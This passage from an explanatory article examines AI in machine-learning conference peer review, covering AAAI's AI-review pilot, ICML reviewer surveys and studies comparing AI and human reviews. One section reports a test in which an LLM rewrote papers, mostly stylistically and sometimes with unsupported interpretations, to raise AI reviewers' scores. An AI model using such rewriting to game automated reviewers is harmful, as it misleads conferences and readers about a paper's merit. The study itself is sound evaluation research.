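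Feedback of this kind may improve review quality, but it gives reviewers more to read and act on. An LLM that explains a difficult proof is more likely to save time, and most ICML reviewers who had used an LLM said it saved them time. A hosted model could therefore make each paper quicker to review, but it would not reduce the number of papers each reviewer has.

### Reviews written by AI

AAAI, a general AI conference, had an AI system write complete reviews for its 2026 meeting. Submissions had roughly doubled in a year, and AAAI had nearly tripled its committee to more than 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labeled AI review.

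The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews included no score or recommendation, and AAAI kept at least two human reviewers on every paper in the first phase.

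Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review, and 2,009 of them were about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they hadn't considered. But they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

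Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% had changed their view of a paper because of it. Responses were voluntary and people knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings partly reflect what they already thought of AI.

The pilot didn't reduce reviewers' work, because the AI reviews were added to the human ones. Some readers also found the AI reviews too long. If ICML had let an AI review replace one human review per paper in 2026, the average load would have fallen from 5.2 papers to about 3.9. That is a bigger reduction than ICLR could expect from its submission limits, and it wouldn't exclude any authors. Whether it would be wise depends on what conferences would lose by giving up one human review per paper.

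Authors may lose very little by getting AI reviews instead of human ones. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

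King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third that of the human reviews. Because an AI judge might favor AI prose, King and Worthington also ran the comparison with human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

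Those reviewers were well paid and carefully chosen, so reluctance or a heavy conference load can't explain why they lost. A hurried conference reviewer would presumably do worse. The result was closer in an evaluation at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where expert scientists judged each point in a review. GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

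Baumann and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI should not write conference reviews yet. They object that AI reviewers all notice the same things and that authors can manipulate them. They converted reviews of 60 ICLR papers into numerical vectors and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for AI reviews. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

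The difference was much smaller in practice. Across all ICLR 2026 reviews, the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers use different models and prompts and may edit the result, which probably preserves some variety that a conference might lose if it ran a single system on every paper.

To test manipulation, Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the 60 papers to get higher scores from an AI reviewer, without any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents and broke no conference rule. The changes were mostly stylistic, and many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results didn't support.

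They also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The comparison may be partly circular, because area chairs saw the scores before deciding and ICLR had alerted them to suspected AI reviews.

AI reviewers' lenient scores are a more serious concern. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, depending on the model, while humans averaged 4.3. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers submitted to a 2017 language processing conference that accepted fewer than a quarter. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two thirds.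 Nobody had given the models a target acceptance rate, so clearer instructions might have made them stricter.

These results are compatible with King and Worthington's, because a single AI review can be more accurate and useful than an expert's, while a second from the same system adds little and neither gives a reliable score. King and Worthington compared reviews meant to help authors revise, and did not measure what would happen if a whole field relied on them. Baumann and colleagues tested older models with a single reviewing prompt, so newer systems may be harder to fool. The evidence is therefore much stronger for using one AI review without a score than for replacing the whole panel with AI.

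EMNLP is testing AI reviews that do not affect decisions. Authors see the AI reviews only after replying to the human reviewers, and then rate the AI reviews' accuracy and relevance. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), the study compares reviews from several AI tools and is meant to guide EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences. Kim and colleagues report that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* evaluated several AI reviewers for checking whether papers are sound and is now deploying one.

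### What ICML's reviewers wanted

In the July survey, Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs about future policy. Most respondents wanted to keep LLMs as assistants. At least 93% of each group would allow reviewers to use an LLM for at least one task if everyone obeyed the rules. Support was strongest for the three uses that the permissive policy already allowed. Far fewer wanted LLMs to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

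Kim and colleagues then asked whether people would change their preferred policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered, 315 explicitly kept their preference and 29 changed it. The rest described a policy but did not make clear whether it was new. Some of those who changed favored a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. Others wanted to allow almost everything and judge only the quality of the review, because they thought unenforceable rules punish honest people.

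People disagreed more about AI-written reviews. Kim and colleagues asked whether ICML should try adding labeled AI reviews to the human ones, as AAAI had done.

| Answer | Share of 1,457 respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, for authors who opt in | 31.7% |
| Yes, for all submissions | 22.2% |
| No | 29.9% |
| Unsure | 16.1% |

53.9% supported some kind of pilot, but fewer than a quarter wanted AI reviews for every paper. In an earlier survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. Opinion may have shifted since, but agreeing to an optional trial is also a smaller commitment than supporting AI reviews in general.

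Kim and colleagues asked how to help people write good reviews and feel responsible for them. Respondents most often wanted conferences to lower their workload by assigning them fewer papers and papers closer to their expertise. Better matching would save reviewers time without any cut in submissions. Respondents also wanted better rewards, such as free registration or credit toward their reputation.

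An AI review that supplements the human ones would not give these reviewers the lower workload they asked for. Kim and colleagues did not ask whether people would accept an AI review in place of a human one if it meant reviewing fewer papers.
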